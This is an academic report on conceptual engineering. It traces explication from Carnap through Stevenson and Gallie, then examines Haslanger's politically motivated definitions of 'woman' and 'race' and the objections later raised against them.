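# Should contested concepts be defined by political and practical aims? Haslanger's argument and its use in existential-risk research

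## What a definition can be for: ideas before 2000

Conceptual engineering is the part of philosophy that studies how to describe, assess and improve concepts. Much of it concerns science and logic, where a better concept is one that makes for better theories. In 2000 the American philosopher Sally Haslanger applied the idea to politics. She argued that for some contested terms, such as "woman" and "race", we should ask what we need the concept for, and that part of the answer is political. The same issue arises wherever a definition influences money, law or attention. Researchers who study existential risk, roughly the risk that humanity ends or permanently loses its future, must decide what counts as such a loss before they can say which dangers deserve funding.

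Disputes of this kind are old. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. State law required fish oil to be inspected for a fee. Samuel Judd, a merchant, had bought barrels of whale oil that had not been inspected, and the inspector, James Maurice, sued him for the penalty. The two men could agree on everything a naturalist might tell them about whales (they breathe air, have warm blood and suckle their young) and still disagree about whether the law covered Judd's barrels. The jury found for Maurice.

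Sometimes more than a fee depends on which word applies. After 2001, American officials used the phrase "enhanced interrogation techniques" for treatment that their critics called torture, which American and international law forbid. In *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, the philosopher Brun (2015) counts the phrase as political newspeak. Two people could know exactly what the interrogators did and still disagree about whether it was torture.

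### Four acts that share a name

People use "defining" for at least four activities. One is reporting how a word is used, as dictionary writers do. English speakers once commonly called whales fish, and a definition of "fish" that includes whales for that reason is a true or false claim about those speakers.

A naturalist wants to find the kind of thing the word refers to. On this view, people who say "fish" have always been referring to a group of animals with some shared nature, and investigation may show that whales never belonged to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the contrast with John Locke's distinction between a thing's real essence and its nominal essence, the "abstract Idea to which the Name is annexed".

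A legislator can stipulate that "fish oil" in a particular act means oil from any animal that lives in the sea. A stipulation cannot be false, though it can be useless or a nuisance.

Revising a meaning involves taking a word already in use, keeping some of what people do with it, and changing the rest to serve a purpose. Brun argues that revision cannot coherently be treated as a mixture of reporting and stipulating. Consider the rule that a person becomes an adult at eighteen. As a stipulation, it makes everyone over that age an adult. As a report of how people talked beforehand, it goes wrong, since they might have hesitated to call some eighteen-year-olds adults. "Adult" therefore cannot mean the same thing in both roles. So a revision needs an old concept, a new one, and a rule that introduces the new one. We judge it by how well the new concept can replace the old one for particular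 purposes.

The whale trial shows how easily these acts can conflict. Judd's side called a naturalist to testify, while Maurice's side appealed to what ordinary people meant by "fish". Both sides could have been right, because they were answering different questions.

### Concept, word and extension

From here on, "concept" means a way of sorting things. A word is a label for a concept, and the concept's extension is the set of things it applies to. A greengrocer's "berry" covers strawberries and blackberries, while a botanist's, in an example of Brun's, excludes both and includes bananas and aubergines. The word expresses two concepts with different extensions, and the greengrocer and the botanist need not disagree about any fruit.

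It is harder to say what concepts are. Eklund, in *Conceptual Engineering in Philosophy*, suggests as a first attempt that they are the basic building blocks of thought, while Brun treats a concept as a term plus the rules for using it. Either account is adequate for this report. Eklund also warns against counting every change of mind as a change of concept. Someone who learns how much potassium a banana contains has a new conception of bananas but probably still has the same concept.

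Distinguishing words from concepts lets us separate many disputes into two questions: which things deserve a word at all, and which word they should get. Eklund points out that two theorists may agree completely on the first question and disagree sharply on the second. If botanists had coined a new term for their category, it would have met all of botany's needs without conflicting with how greengrocers use the existing word.

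### Carnap's explication

The classic method for revising concepts comes from Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of logic and science, who called it explication and explained it most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He described the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The old concept is called the explicandum and the new one is called the explicatum. Carnap thought "replacing" was a better verb than "transforming", because the old and new concepts are different even when they share a word.

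Explication begins with clarifying which use of a word is at issue. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, gives the example of the logician Alfred Tarski, whose explication of "true" covers its use in "true sentence" but not in "true friend". The next step is to lay down rules for the new concept. Carnap offered four criteria for judging the result: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

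One of Carnap's examples was "warm". The word is precise enough for everyday talk about a bath or a day. Scientists needed more precision, so they moved from "warm" to "warmer than" and then to degrees on a scale.

Temperature is similar to the old concept in that most of what we call warm has a higher temperature than most of what we call cold, so we can often use a thermometer instead of a hand. The match need not be perfect. On a winter morning, a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it, though both may have the same temperature. Temperature is also more exact, since two people who would argue about "warm" can read the same number on a thermometer, and a thermometer can detect differences too small to feel.

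Carnap called a concept fruitful if it can be used to state many general laws. Temperature is more fruitful than warmth, for example, because the laws that relate a gas's pressure to its volume need it, while hardly any laws can be stated in terms of warmth. Carnap gave the least weight to simplicity, both of the definition and of the laws. It mainly helps in choosing between concepts that meet the other criteria about equally well.

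The criteria can conflict, and Carnap was willing to accept less similarity to the old concept. The everyday concept of fish included whales, but the biologists' replacement, which he called *piscis* (roughly, "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate"), excludes them. On his account, the biologists did not need to claim that anyone was misusing English. They had chosen a concept that supports more general statements, and fishmongers could keep using the old one. Brun argues that *piscis* may be no less vague than "fish", so greater exactness cannot be the reason to prefer it. He would require only that a new concept be no vaguer than the old one.

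Carnap's work on confirmation shows how much a purely theoretical purpose can achieve. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that a few harmless-looking principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. A short version of the argument needs two principles:

- If a hypothesis entails the evidence, the evidence confirms the hypothesis.
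- If evidence confirms a hypothesis, it also confirms whatever follows from that hypothesis.

For any evidence E and any unrelated hypothesis H, the combined claim "E and H" entails E, so E confirms the combined claim. The combined claim also entails H, so E confirms H.

Carnap's remedy was to distinguish two senses of "confirms". In the first, E confirms H when P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some fixed threshold. In the second, E confirms H when it makes H more probable than it was, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1 per cent to 10 per cent confirms it in the second sense, but not in the first if the threshold is one half. Leaving aside probabilities of zero and one, the principle about entailment holds only for raised probability, and the principle about consequences holds only for the threshold. Since neither concept satisfies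 both principles, the absurd conclusion no longer follows. Carnap admitted in the preface to his second edition that he had confused the two concepts in parts of the first.

Carnap did not think that a concept had one correct explication. Mathematicians, for example, have defined the number two as {{Ø}} and as {Ø, {Ø}}. These are different sets, but arithmetic works with either. Brun reads Carnap's later writings as treating the choice of an explicatum as a practical decision that depends on the problem one wants to solve.

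This did not satisfy Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher who held that philosophy should describe how our ordinary concepts work. He objected in 1963 that to replace a concept is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from muddled ordinary wording and disappear when the muddle is cleared up. Brun answers more modestly that a botanist's definition of "berry" changes the subject in a kitchen but not in a botany class, so anyone revising a concept should say beforehand which uses the new one must preserve. I think this answer is more useful than Carnap's if one drops the claim that revising concepts makes philosophical problems disappear. Brun accepts Strawson's objection in cases where the old concept is itself what we want to understand.

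Carnap called this work engineering, but the phrase "conceptual engineering" came later. Richard Creath, who edited Carnap's correspondence with W. V. Quine, apparently used it first, around 1990. Eklund lists Simon Blackburn in 1999 and Robert Brandom in 2001 among the other early users. The ambition is much older than the phrase. Eklund begins his survey with Nietzsche, who told philosophers they must "no longer accept concepts as a gift".

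### Stevenson's persuasive definitions

The American moral philosopher Charles Stevenson was interested in words that people have strong feelings about, and in what happens when someone redefines them. His paper "Persuasive Definitions" appeared in the journal *Mind* in 1938 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Charles Leslie Stevenson*).

Stevenson held that many words both describe something and express an attitude towards it. A persuasive definition changes the description but keeps the attitude. Suppose a community uses "cultured" for people who are widely read and acquainted with the arts, and admires them for it. A speaker who wants to redirect that admiration says that real culture is imaginative sensitivity. If the listeners accept this, they come to admire the sensitive instead of the well-read, without hearing any argument that sensitivity deserves admiration. Stevenson described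 the aim as "a redirection of people's attitudes", which a speaker may pursue "consciously or unconsciously" (quoted in *Definition (4)*, from the French linguistics laboratory ICAR). Words like "true" and "real" often signal a persuasive definition, as in Aldous Huxley's mockery of the die-hard who explains that conservatism is true socialism.

Stevenson's kind of definition has the same parts as Carnap's method: an old concept, a new concept, and a rule that introduces the new one. But it depends more on keeping the old word. A biologist could use *piscis* instead of "fish" without losing anything, while the speaker in Stevenson's example has to keep "cultured" because a newly coined word would carry no admiration.

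That dependence suggests trickery but does not prove it. According to the paper *Persuasive Definition*, Stevenson himself acknowledged that people can make persuasive definitions legitimately. The paper looks for a criterion that would identify the illegitimate ones, and rejects one that Keith Burgess-Jackson had proposed. If some persuasive definitions are legitimate, a critic who calls a definition persuasive still has to say what is wrong with it. A speaker might have excellent reasons for thinking that a community admires the wrong people, but the definition by itself lets her skip giving them.

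### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

Both Carnap and Stevenson write as if somebody could eventually get a new definition accepted. The British philosopher W. B. Gallie doubted this for one class of concepts. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie 1956) starts with two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or in tempera. They share an understanding of what "painted in oils" means, so they know what sort of evidence would settle the matter. If they disagree instead about whether the picture is a work of art, they may have no such shared understanding.

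Gallie called a concept essentially contested if its proper use inevitably involves endless disputes about what that use is. He set out seven conditions for such concepts, which "democracy" illustrates. Calling a country a democracy is normally praise. What we praise has several parts, such as voters' power to remove a government, equality among citizens, and their active share in public life. People rank these parts differently, and so describe the same country differently. New circumstances can change what democracy requires in ways nobody could have predicted. Each party knows that others contest its use of the word, and all of them trace their use to some common model or tradition. Finally, Gallie thought that continuing competition between the parties might lead to a better use of the concept than any of them would have reached alone.

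This problem differs from vagueness. People who disagree about whether a seventeen-year-old is an adult still agree about infants and pensioners, and a legislature can end the argument by setting an age. People who argue about democracy disagree about what is central to the concept, so a legislature could not settle their dispute in the same way without taking a side.

This account depends heavily on the shared model. Without it, the parties might be like the greengrocer and the botanist, who use one word for two concepts and would have nothing left to argue about once they noticed. It can be hard to tell whether the parties to a dispute share a concept. Even if they don't, the greengrocer's remedy of giving each concept its own word is unlikely to satisfy people who disagree about democracy. Each side wants the word "democracy" because, as Stevenson argued, the praise goes with it. Gallie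 had no general rule for deciding who should get it.

### The question left over

Carnap allowed purposes to decide between concepts, but all four of his criteria are ones a theorist would care about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also wanted to reshape the conceptual system people use to decide how to arrange their lives and societies. Yet the criteria don't help with weighing the social good a definition might do against a loss of similarity. Stevenson did write about definitions with political effects, and he treated them as a technique for influencing people, legitimate on some occasions and suspect on others.

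Brun treats Haslanger's proposal and explication as projects with the same structure but different aims. He also says that the theoretical enterprise behind an explication must eventually be argued for, and it is hard to see why a political enterprise should need less argument. Can a political purpose ever be a good reason, and not only a motive, for defining a word in a certain way?

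## Haslanger's argument of 2000

In *Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?*, Haslanger (2000) argued that contested concepts can be defined by political and practical aims. She thought people building a theory to fight injustice should begin with the second question in her title. Facts about bodies and societies are relevant to the answer, but on her view we can't determine what gender or race is from those facts alone.

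Haslanger relies on a distinction between sex and gender that many feminist theorists draw. She uses "male" and "female" for kinds of body, and "man" and "woman" for positions in a society. In *Future Genders?*, a later and plainer restatement, she compares being a woman with being a landlord. If every landlord, and nobody else, had only four toes on the left foot, a doctor could recognise landlords by their feet, but the missing toe would not make anyone a landlord. People are landlords because they own property and let it to tenants.

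### Three ways of asking what knowledge is

Someone who asks "What is knowledge?" may want any of three things, and Haslanger describes a project for each.

In a conceptual project, we try to spell out the concept of knowledge we already have. For example, if a traveller glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time, she has a true belief about the time and some reason for holding it, but most people hesitate to say that she knows the time. We can adjust our definition to fit that judgement, or give up the judgement if the definition has enough else in its favour. Philosophers call this back-and-forth reflective equilibrium.

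A descriptive project about knowledge studies the things we call knowledge, whatever our idea of them may be. An investigator might collect clear cases and look for a common nature, perhaps a reliable way of forming beliefs. The common nature can be social rather than physical or biological. For example, one could survey everything that people have counted as a democracy and look for a social kind that explains why they grouped those cases together.

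In the third project, which Haslanger called analytical, we ask why we need a concept of knowledge at all. Perhaps we need it to pick out people whose word we can rely on. If so, we should ask whether our present concept does that well, and adopt a better one if it doesn't.

The name "analytical" was confusing because philosophers use "conceptual analysis" for the conceptual project. By 2005 Haslanger was calling the analytical project "ameliorative", which is now the usual name. The conceptual project resembles a dictionary writer's work, and the descriptive project resembles a naturalist's. Ameliorative inquiry revises meanings, though Haslanger says that in the extreme case it amounts to stipulating the meaning of a new term.

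She also says that the projects overlap, and her own paper combines the second and third, as an example can show. A nightclub might claim to admit anyone who is smartly dressed, while its doorman turns away people who look over forty. "Smartly dressed" is the manifest concept, the one people take themselves to be applying. The operative concept, which governs who gets in, is about age. Haslanger suspected that talk of women and races might similarly seem to be about bodies but track social positions. But she declined to defend the claim that such talk is "really" about these positions. Her priority was to work out how we might usefully revise what we mean.

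### The argument step by step

The reasoning is spread over the paper's first two sections. In order, it runs as follows.

1. There are too many truths for the pursuit of truth alone to guide a theory.
2. The questions and purposes behind an inquiry determine which truths are significant.
3. A feminist and antiracist theory has political purposes, since its task is to provide effective tools for fighting injustice.
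4. Neither ordinary usage nor the world alone settles how such a theory should define terms like "woman" and "race".
5. So it is our responsibility to define those terms for the theory's purposes.

Haslanger supports the first step by pointing out how many truths she could state about her physical surroundings. "Truths are too easy to come by," she writes, and a random collection of them is not a theory. For the second step, she cites 1995 work by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. A doctor studying lung disease, for example, records how much her patients smoke but ignores their middle names, because those facts don't help answer her question.

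These two steps are hard to deny, partly because they are so modest. The doctor's purpose determines which facts she records but doesn't change the facts. People often don't need to state such purposes, because everyone involved understands them. Haslanger thinks they do need to when a debate has broken down and the parties are talking at cross-purposes.

The third step is about people who already share certain aims. Haslanger asks what someone who accepts feminism and antiracism needs from the concepts of gender and race, but she does not argue for either position in the paper. People with terrible aims could take the same five steps. In the American South under racial segregation, the "one drop" rule classed a person with any known Black ancestor as Black, and that definition suited segregationists well. Haslanger guards against such uses by asking which concepts would serve our "legitimate"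 purposes. The argument is therefore incomplete until someone defends those purposes, as Brun also said of explication.

Usage and evidence still matter under the fourth step. Haslanger wants a definition to respond to some aspects of how people talk, and she wants her categories to match groups that exist. She denies only that either consideration is overriding. Even if a linguist recorded every use of "woman" and a biologist described every difference between bodies, we would still have to choose which of many possible groupings a theory of injustice needs.

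Choosing a category for political or practical reasons leaves open whether anything belongs to it, so theorists can't define their way to the conclusions they want. I can define a "ghost tax" as a tax on dead people's wages, but I would have to look at the world's tax codes to find out whether any government levies one. Similarly, if Haslanger defines women as people who occupy a certain subordinate position, historians and social scientists still have to find out who occupies it, and in what respects.

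Her general aim of fighting injustice does not yet tell us which definition to choose. Haslanger makes it more specific by listing four concerns:

- The concepts should help to identify and explain lasting inequalities between males and females, and between people of different "colours". This includes showing where social forces are at work under the guise of biology.
- They should allow for differences within each group as well as similarities, because racism, sexism and class affect people in combination.
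- They should help to trace the influence of gender and race in areas that are not obviously about either, such as art, religion, science and law.
- They should take seriously the ability of women and people of colour to act for themselves and to change their circumstances.

Haslanger uses "colour" to mean all the bodily features that people treat as markers of race, including hair texture and eye shape. The paper deals mainly with the first two concerns. She was not trying to explain how males came to dominate females, because she thought a theorist should first be able to say what kind of injustice needs explaining and who suffers it.

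### The definition of "woman"

Two problems had led some feminist theorists to doubt that any single account of women could succeed. The commonality problem, for which Haslanger cites Elizabeth Spelman, is that females of different times and places may have nothing social in common. A medieval abbess and a modern bus driver, for example, may share no social role or experience. The normativity problem, for which she cites Judith Butler, is that every definition favours some females over others. It makes those who don't fit it seem less than real women, and it becomes a standard for anyone who wants to be one.

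Haslanger's definition has three clauses. In plain words, someone is a woman if and only if:

1. People regularly, and for the most part, see or imagine in her body features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
2. According to the dominant ideology of her society, someone with those features ought to occupy certain social positions, and those positions are in fact subordinate.
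3. Her meeting the first two conditions plays a part in making her position subordinate in at least one respect.

Suppose a bank manager's directors have never considered her for the board because they assume that she will leave to have children. She meets the first clause even if she cannot have children, because the clause is about what people presume. She meets the second if her society holds that mothers belong at home and that position is in fact subordinate, even if the society praises motherhood. She meets the third because the directors' assumption has kept her off the board. She still fits the definition if she earns more than nearly every male in the building, since it requires a disadvantage in only some respect.

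The definition of "man" is the same except that the features are those people associate with a male's role in reproduction, and the positions are privileged. Haslanger draws her idea of subordination from the feminist philosophers Marilyn Frye and Iris Marion Young. Young named five forms of oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and systematic violence. She thought oppression often comes from the ordinary behaviour of well-meaning people. The bank's directors need not dislike women, and nobody need have planned the system that keeps women off boards. Haslanger acknowledges that she borrows the outline of a theory of oppression and that the theory has unresolved difficulties.

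Haslanger answers the commonality problem by defining women in terms of the kind of position they occupy and leaving the details open. A Chinese woman of the 1790s and an American woman of the 1990s may face very different forms of oppression, but both count as women if ideas about the female body play the required part in their disadvantage. Haslanger admits that this makes the definition very abstract. We can use it to decide what sort of thing to look for in a society, but we have to study the society to learn what form the disadvantage takes there.

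A person's sex can also matter differently in different situations. Haslanger observes that in the United States, being both Black and male makes someone a target for certain kinds of violence, for example by the police. Being male is not an advantage in those situations, though Black men do benefit from it in others. She therefore adds a definition of *functioning* as a woman or a man in a particular context. A Black man at a police stop may not be functioning as a man in her sense, but he isn't functioning as a woman either, since nobody is treating him as female.

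### The parallel for race

Haslanger defines a racialised group in nearly the same way. People take certain bodily features, real or imagined, as evidence that the group's members have ancestors from a particular region. Under the local ideology, those features make certain social positions appropriate for the members, and these positions are in fact subordinate or privileged. Being seen this way also helps put the members in such positions. The definition covers privileged groups as well as subordinate ones, so White people in the United States are a racialised group, just as Black people are.

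Races in this sense depend on time and place. Haslanger says Americans once racialised the Irish, the Italians and the Germans and no longer do. Brazilians and Americans also have different criteria for who counts as Black, so a person could change race by moving from one country to the other. Haslanger suggests reserving the word "ethnicity" for groups that are like races but whose supposed origins bring them neither systematic privilege nor subordination.

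### Two hard cases

The definition of "woman" gives strange results for some people. A female whom everybody recognises as female, but who suffers no disadvantage because of it, isn't a woman under this definition because she fails the third clause. Haslanger doubts that there are many such people, if any, but grants that there could be.

A female who is not oppressed would be a counterexample to Haslanger's definition of "woman" if it were a report of ordinary English, since nearly every speaker would call her a woman. Haslanger replies that her definition is meant to capture a category that matters to feminist politics, not to report usage. Females who are not oppressed fall outside that category, and she writes that, relative to the values guiding the project, "they are not the ones who matter."

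This is also her answer to the normativity problem. Every definition gives some facts more importance than others, so she thinks we should choose those facts on the basis of values we state openly. An account that leaves some females out is objectionable if the omission conflicts with those values. She also does not expect the definition to become an ideal for females to live up to, because few people would aspire to a position defined by its disadvantages.

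I think the reply succeeds for the female who is not oppressed, because a theory of sex-based injustice loses little by leaving her out. But the reply only answers the objection that the definition misdescribes ordinary English usage. A definition chosen for a purpose can also fail by serving that purpose badly, and a case that isn't a counterexample in the usual sense may still be evidence of that.

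Suppose that a female in 1890 lives as a man to work as a ship's carpenter, and everyone she meets takes her for a male. She fails the first clause of Haslanger's definition of a woman, so she isn't one. If being taken for a male brings her the usual privileges, she is a man by Haslanger's definition. Haslanger endorses results of this kind because she set out to define social positions. In a note on race, she says that people who have the ancestry associated with a racialised group but pass as members of another group do not belong to the first. She compares them with females who function socially as men, and males who function socially as women.

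Yet the carpenter hides her body because of how her society treats females, and she would lose her job if her employer found out. The first of Haslanger's four concerns was to identify inequalities between females and males, but her definition puts the carpenter, whose whole life is arranged around such an inequality, on the privileged side of it. This counts against the definition by the paper's own standard.

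Haslanger's account of race includes people whom a society *would* mark and subordinate if they were there, so Black Africans who have never visited the United States can count as members of a group that Americans racialise. A similar clause in her account of gender might help by covering people who would be subordinated if others knew their sex. Trans people raise a larger problem. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Haslanger on Race and Gender* notes, Katharine Jenkins later proposed that "woman" should, at least for now, refer to a gender identity.

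### A day with no women

Haslanger writes that feminists should hope to bring about "a day when there are no more women". By "women" she means people who are disadvantaged because they are presumed to have female bodies. A society that ended this disadvantage would have no women in her sense, but it could have as many females as before. Similarly, a country could abolish landlords without harming the people who had been landlords.

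Haslanger considers leaving hierarchy out of the definitions. We could then say that women are subordinate in some societies and equal in others, and we would have words for describing a just future. She partly accepts this alternative, keeping hierarchy in "man" and "woman" but defining "gender" more broadly, as any social position that people connect with bodies' reproductive capacities. Men and women are then only two possible genders. A just society might have others that involve no hierarchy, perhaps with legal protections for people who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

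In *Future Genders?* she argues that race is different. A just society has to take account of the physical burden that bearing children places on some people, but she finds no comparable reason for it to sort people by colour. Sickle-cell anaemia doesn't provide one, although many Americans think of it as a Black disease. The gene is common where malaria has been common. It occurs among people with ancestors from central and western Africa but not southern Africa, and also among Greeks, Turks, Indians and Sicilians. A health service should therefore ask who carries the gene rather than what race people are.

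Haslanger's comparison of gender and race is a good illustration of ameliorative inquiry. She begins with parallel definitions of the two, asks what a just society would need each concept for, and gets two different answers. Studying how people use the words would not have given her these answers, and she needed facts about reproduction and disease to reach them.

### Taking over an existing word

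Haslanger could have given her categories new names, and she recognised that calling them "woman" and "race" needed a separate justification. She set two conditions for taking over an ordinary word.

Her semantic condition is that the "central functions of the term remain the same", though its meaning may change. A new meaning might meet this condition by helping to organise or explain a core set of the things that people use the ordinary word to describe. The condition is meant to distinguish revising a concept from starting an unrelated project. Philosophers later debated this distinction under the name "topic continuity".

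Haslanger's definition of "woman" arguably meets this condition. People use the word to describe who does most of the childcare or who could not vote in 1900, and her category helps to explain those facts. But they also use it to decide whom to invite for cervical screening, and her definition is a poor guide there because it leaves out the ship's carpenter. Whether the definition preserves the word's central functions depends on which functions we call central, and people with different purposes will choose differently. Her semantic condition is therefore less independent of politics than it looks.

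Her political condition is more complicated, and she doubts that anyone could state it in general terms. Whether a change meets it depends on whether the goals are acceptable and the values behind them justified, on the effects of the change (including unintended ones), and on the politics of the situation in which people are speaking. She illustrates the danger with the writer Trey Ellis's response to a *New York Times* editorial in favour of replacing "Black" with "African-American". Ellis objected to being told what to call himself by people who had settled the matter at a cocktail party he had not been invited to.

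Despite this danger, Haslanger wanted to keep the old words because they affect how people see themselves. Calling someone a woman describes her but also invokes expectations about how she should behave, and many people accept some of those expectations as part of who they are. When Haslanger says "I am a White woman" in her new sense, she means that her society disadvantages her as a woman and favours her as White. She hoped that people who described themselves this way would see how far injustice had shaped them, and would refuse to go on living as men, women or members of races.

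Haslanger asks whether it is disingenuous to choose the words "woman" and "man" because they are part of how people understand themselves, and then attach them to concepts that are not. In Stevenson's account of persuasive definitions, a speaker who redefines "cultured" relies on listeners to go on admiring whatever the word applies to. Haslanger instead relies on people to go on applying "woman" and "man" to themselves, and wants the new description to change how they feel about doing so. She also tells them what she is doing and why, which Stevenson's speaker can avoid. That makes her proposal more honest than a typical persuasive definition, though it doesn't show that the change would do any good.

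Haslanger seems to have taken this point seriously. She says that the usefulness of her terminology will depend on who uses it and where, and that she does not want to prescribe it for every context. She makes a larger concession near the end, where she says she is less committed to the claim that her definitions capture what gender and race are than to the claim that a feminist and antiracist theory needs these categories. She is willing to give up the words themselves, writing, "If someone else is determined to have those terms, I'll use different ones."

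### Does the argument reach the word?

Suppose Haslanger had called her category "class W" and kept the usual meaning of "woman". All five steps of her argument would still hold. There would still be too many truths, and a feminist theory would still need a way to choose among them and have a use for a category of people whose presumed sex puts them at a disadvantage. She could ask how large class W is and how its members live, and hope that it will one day be empty. The steps show that political aims can be a good reason for having a concept, but not that the concept should be called "woman".

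In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, Chalmers (2020) makes the same distinction in general terms. He argues that a new word serves theoretical purposes as well as an old one, but that the practical effects differ because people have strong associations with familiar words and are reluctant to learn new ones. His clearest example is marriage. A government can let same-sex couples form civil unions, but "civil union" lacks the associations and established legal roles of "marriage", so campaigners who wanted those for same-sex couples had good reason to want the word.

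To justify using the word "woman" in the new sense, Haslanger's argument needs at least two more premises. The first is that doing so would serve the theory's legitimate purposes better than using a new term. The second is that this gain would outweigh the disadvantages for people who rely on the old sense or identify with it. The first premise is largely a prediction about how listeners would respond, and the second also requires a judgement about whose interests count. Haslanger gives reasons for optimism about the first, based on how words for social groups affect the people they describe, but she offers no evidence of what happens when people adopt her definitions.

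The philosopher Louise Antony shares Haslanger's view that gender is a social hierarchy that we should dismantle, but her *Politics, Words, and Concepts* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that redefining "woman" would help. Antony was an activist in the early 1970s and thinks that the old concept of a woman served her movement perfectly well. The activists' task was to correct false beliefs, such as the belief that women are by nature fit only for domestic life. If we define women as subordinate, she argues, "women are subordinated" becomes true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and has no political significance.

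The substantive claim can still be stated in other words. Under Haslanger's definition, it becomes "most females are women", which nobody could establish without studying how societies treat females. Antony's objection is therefore weak against Haslanger's category, but stronger against her use of the word "women" for it. Someone who denies that women are at a disadvantage will not change his mind on learning that a philosopher has made it true by definition, and he may suspect a trick. A campaigner who wants to tell him something he doesn't already believe is better off using "women" in the ordinary sense.

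Antony accepts redefining words for political reasons. She approves of the legal changes that extended "marriage" to same-sex couples and of those that ended a husband's exemption from the charge of raping his wife. She thinks we can change what our words refer to but cannot revise the concepts themselves. Her disagreement with Haslanger is therefore partly about what concepts are, not only about how far political aims may justify changing language.

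We may also not need to choose a single concept. Chalmers asks why we should not keep both, since a biological concept of woman might be unjust for some social purposes and still useful in medicine. Haslanger could agree, since she said that we probably need several concepts to understand the subordination of women and racialised groups. But two concepts can share a word only if listeners can tell which one a speaker means, and a law or an official form may have room for only one definition. Haslanger is willing to use other terms, which would prevent a dispute over the word in her own case, but this provides no rule for cases in which two groups both have legitimate purposes and neither will give up the word.

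## Objections and revisions, 2005 to 2016

Haslanger said in 2000 that she was not reporting what people mean by "woman" and "race". Critics could still ask whether definitions so far from ordinary speech were about women and races at all. She gave her first full answer in *What Are We Talking About?* (2005), which went further than the earlier paper by suggesting that her definitions might describe what people had been talking about all along.

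### Late for school

Haslanger begins with her son Isaac's school. The district counted pupils as tardy if they reached their classroom after the 8:25 bell, and a school could suspend or hold back pupils who were tardy too often. One morning, when the family was running late, Isaac told her not to worry because it was Wednesday. On Wednesdays his teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period, and marked everyone who had arrived by then as present.

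The district's rule is the manifest concept of tardiness, the one people at the school would state if asked. The operative concept is the one that governed whose name went on the list, and in Isaac's classroom it allowed an extra half-hour or so on Wednesdays. Neither concept is obviously the right one. Haslanger imagines a teacher defending a girl who came in two minutes after the bell, while the other children were still hanging up their coats. The girl was tardy by the rule, but the teacher could reasonably say that she wasn't.

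The school might therefore ask why it wants a record of tardiness. If the purpose is to find children who miss part of a lesson, the best definition would ignore the two minutes children spend hanging up their coats. Haslanger uses the term "target concept" for the concept that would best serve our legitimate purposes.

When the three concepts differ, the remedy depends on which one is wrong. If the district's rule is a good one, Isaac's teacher should start following it. If the teacher has been recording something more useful than the rule describes, the school should correct the rule. Even a school that applies its rule perfectly may be recording the wrong thing. Haslanger thinks race and gender resemble the case in which the teacher's practice is more useful than the rule. People are keeping track of social positions, which are worth tracking, though they believe they are sorting one another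 by nature.

### The comparison with water

She defends this by appealing to semantic externalism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on the world and the community, not only on what speakers have in mind. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O. According to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, they could do this because they used the word for certain samples, such as the liquid in their rivers, and for anything else of the same kind. If a different liquid filled the rivers of a distant planet, its inhabitants' word "water" would refer to that liquid, even if they thought about it exactly as we think about ours.

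Haslanger extends the idea from chemistry to society. A word can pick out what she calls an objective type, a group whose members have more in common than a random collection would. They may share a relation to other people. So we could gather clear cases of women, or of members of a race, and use history and social science to find out what unites them. If they share a position in a hierarchy, then the word has referred to that position whatever its users believed, and telling them so would be "news, but not conceptual revision".

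Haslanger gives the example of a town where most people think that evergreens are plants with needles, but the gardeners use the word for any plant that stays green all winter, including hollies and rhododendrons. We can reasonably conclude that the townspeople have a false belief about evergreens, and that a gardener who corrects them has not changed the word's meaning. If "woman" works the same way, the fact that most speakers have never thought of women as a subordinate class is not an objection to Haslanger's definition.

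Whether "woman" does work in that way depends on what the clear cases have in common, which is usually several things. Haslanger recognises this difficulty and suggests that we might specify the sort of type we want, or else choose the type with the greatest unity. The second suggestion is awkward for her. Marie Curie, Rosa Parks and the woman next door have probably all suffered some disadvantage because people took their bodies to be female, but they are also all adult human females, and a biologist could fairly say that this group has at least as much unity. Her case is stronger for race, since she holds that the people we call Black, White or Asian have no biological nature in common, though philosophers such as Philip Kitcher and Robin Andreasen defend a biological account.

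It can also be unclear which cases to start from. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Haslanger teaches, a student could receive an "incomplete" for a course only after submitting 80 per cent of the work. Suppose many lecturers quietly give incompletes to students who have done less, each believing that colleagues keep to the rule. A strict lecturer would call these grades mistakes, while a lenient one would call them typical incompletes. An investigator who wants to know what incompletes "really are" must first decide whose examples to use. Haslanger says that how to proceed in such cases is mainly a pragmatic, political and rhetorical matter. She believes that a social category is sometimes the only reasonable answer to what we are talking about, but she does not argue for this in the paper.

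In *Social Kinds, Conceptual Analysis, and the Operative Concept*, Diaz-Leon (2012) objected to the comparison with natural kinds, arguing that the case for externalism about them lends little support to Haslanger's conclusion. Water had one hidden structure for chemists to find, whereas the dispute over "woman" is about which of several known facts about women the word's meaning depends on.

### Saul's objections

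In 2006, Haslanger and the philosopher of language Jennifer Saul debated these ideas in a pair of papers. Haslanger argued that theories meant to debunk our ordinary understanding of a social group are bound to seem counterintuitive. Saul replied that Haslanger's definitions were a poor account of what people mean and might also be bad for feminist politics.

Haslanger (2013), in *Race, Intersectionality, and Method*, quotes and answers comments in which the philosopher Charles Mills later summarised Saul's case. On his summary, people do not use "woman" to signal that someone is subordinate, nor do they distinguish it from "female" as Haslanger does. Someone who ticks "female" on one form and "woman" on another will normally think she has given the same answer twice. Saul even suggested that ordinary speakers may have no concepts of race and gender, as opposed to colour and sex. If so, there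 may be no operative concept of gender for social theory to uncover, which is a more basic problem than a gap between the manifest and operative concepts.

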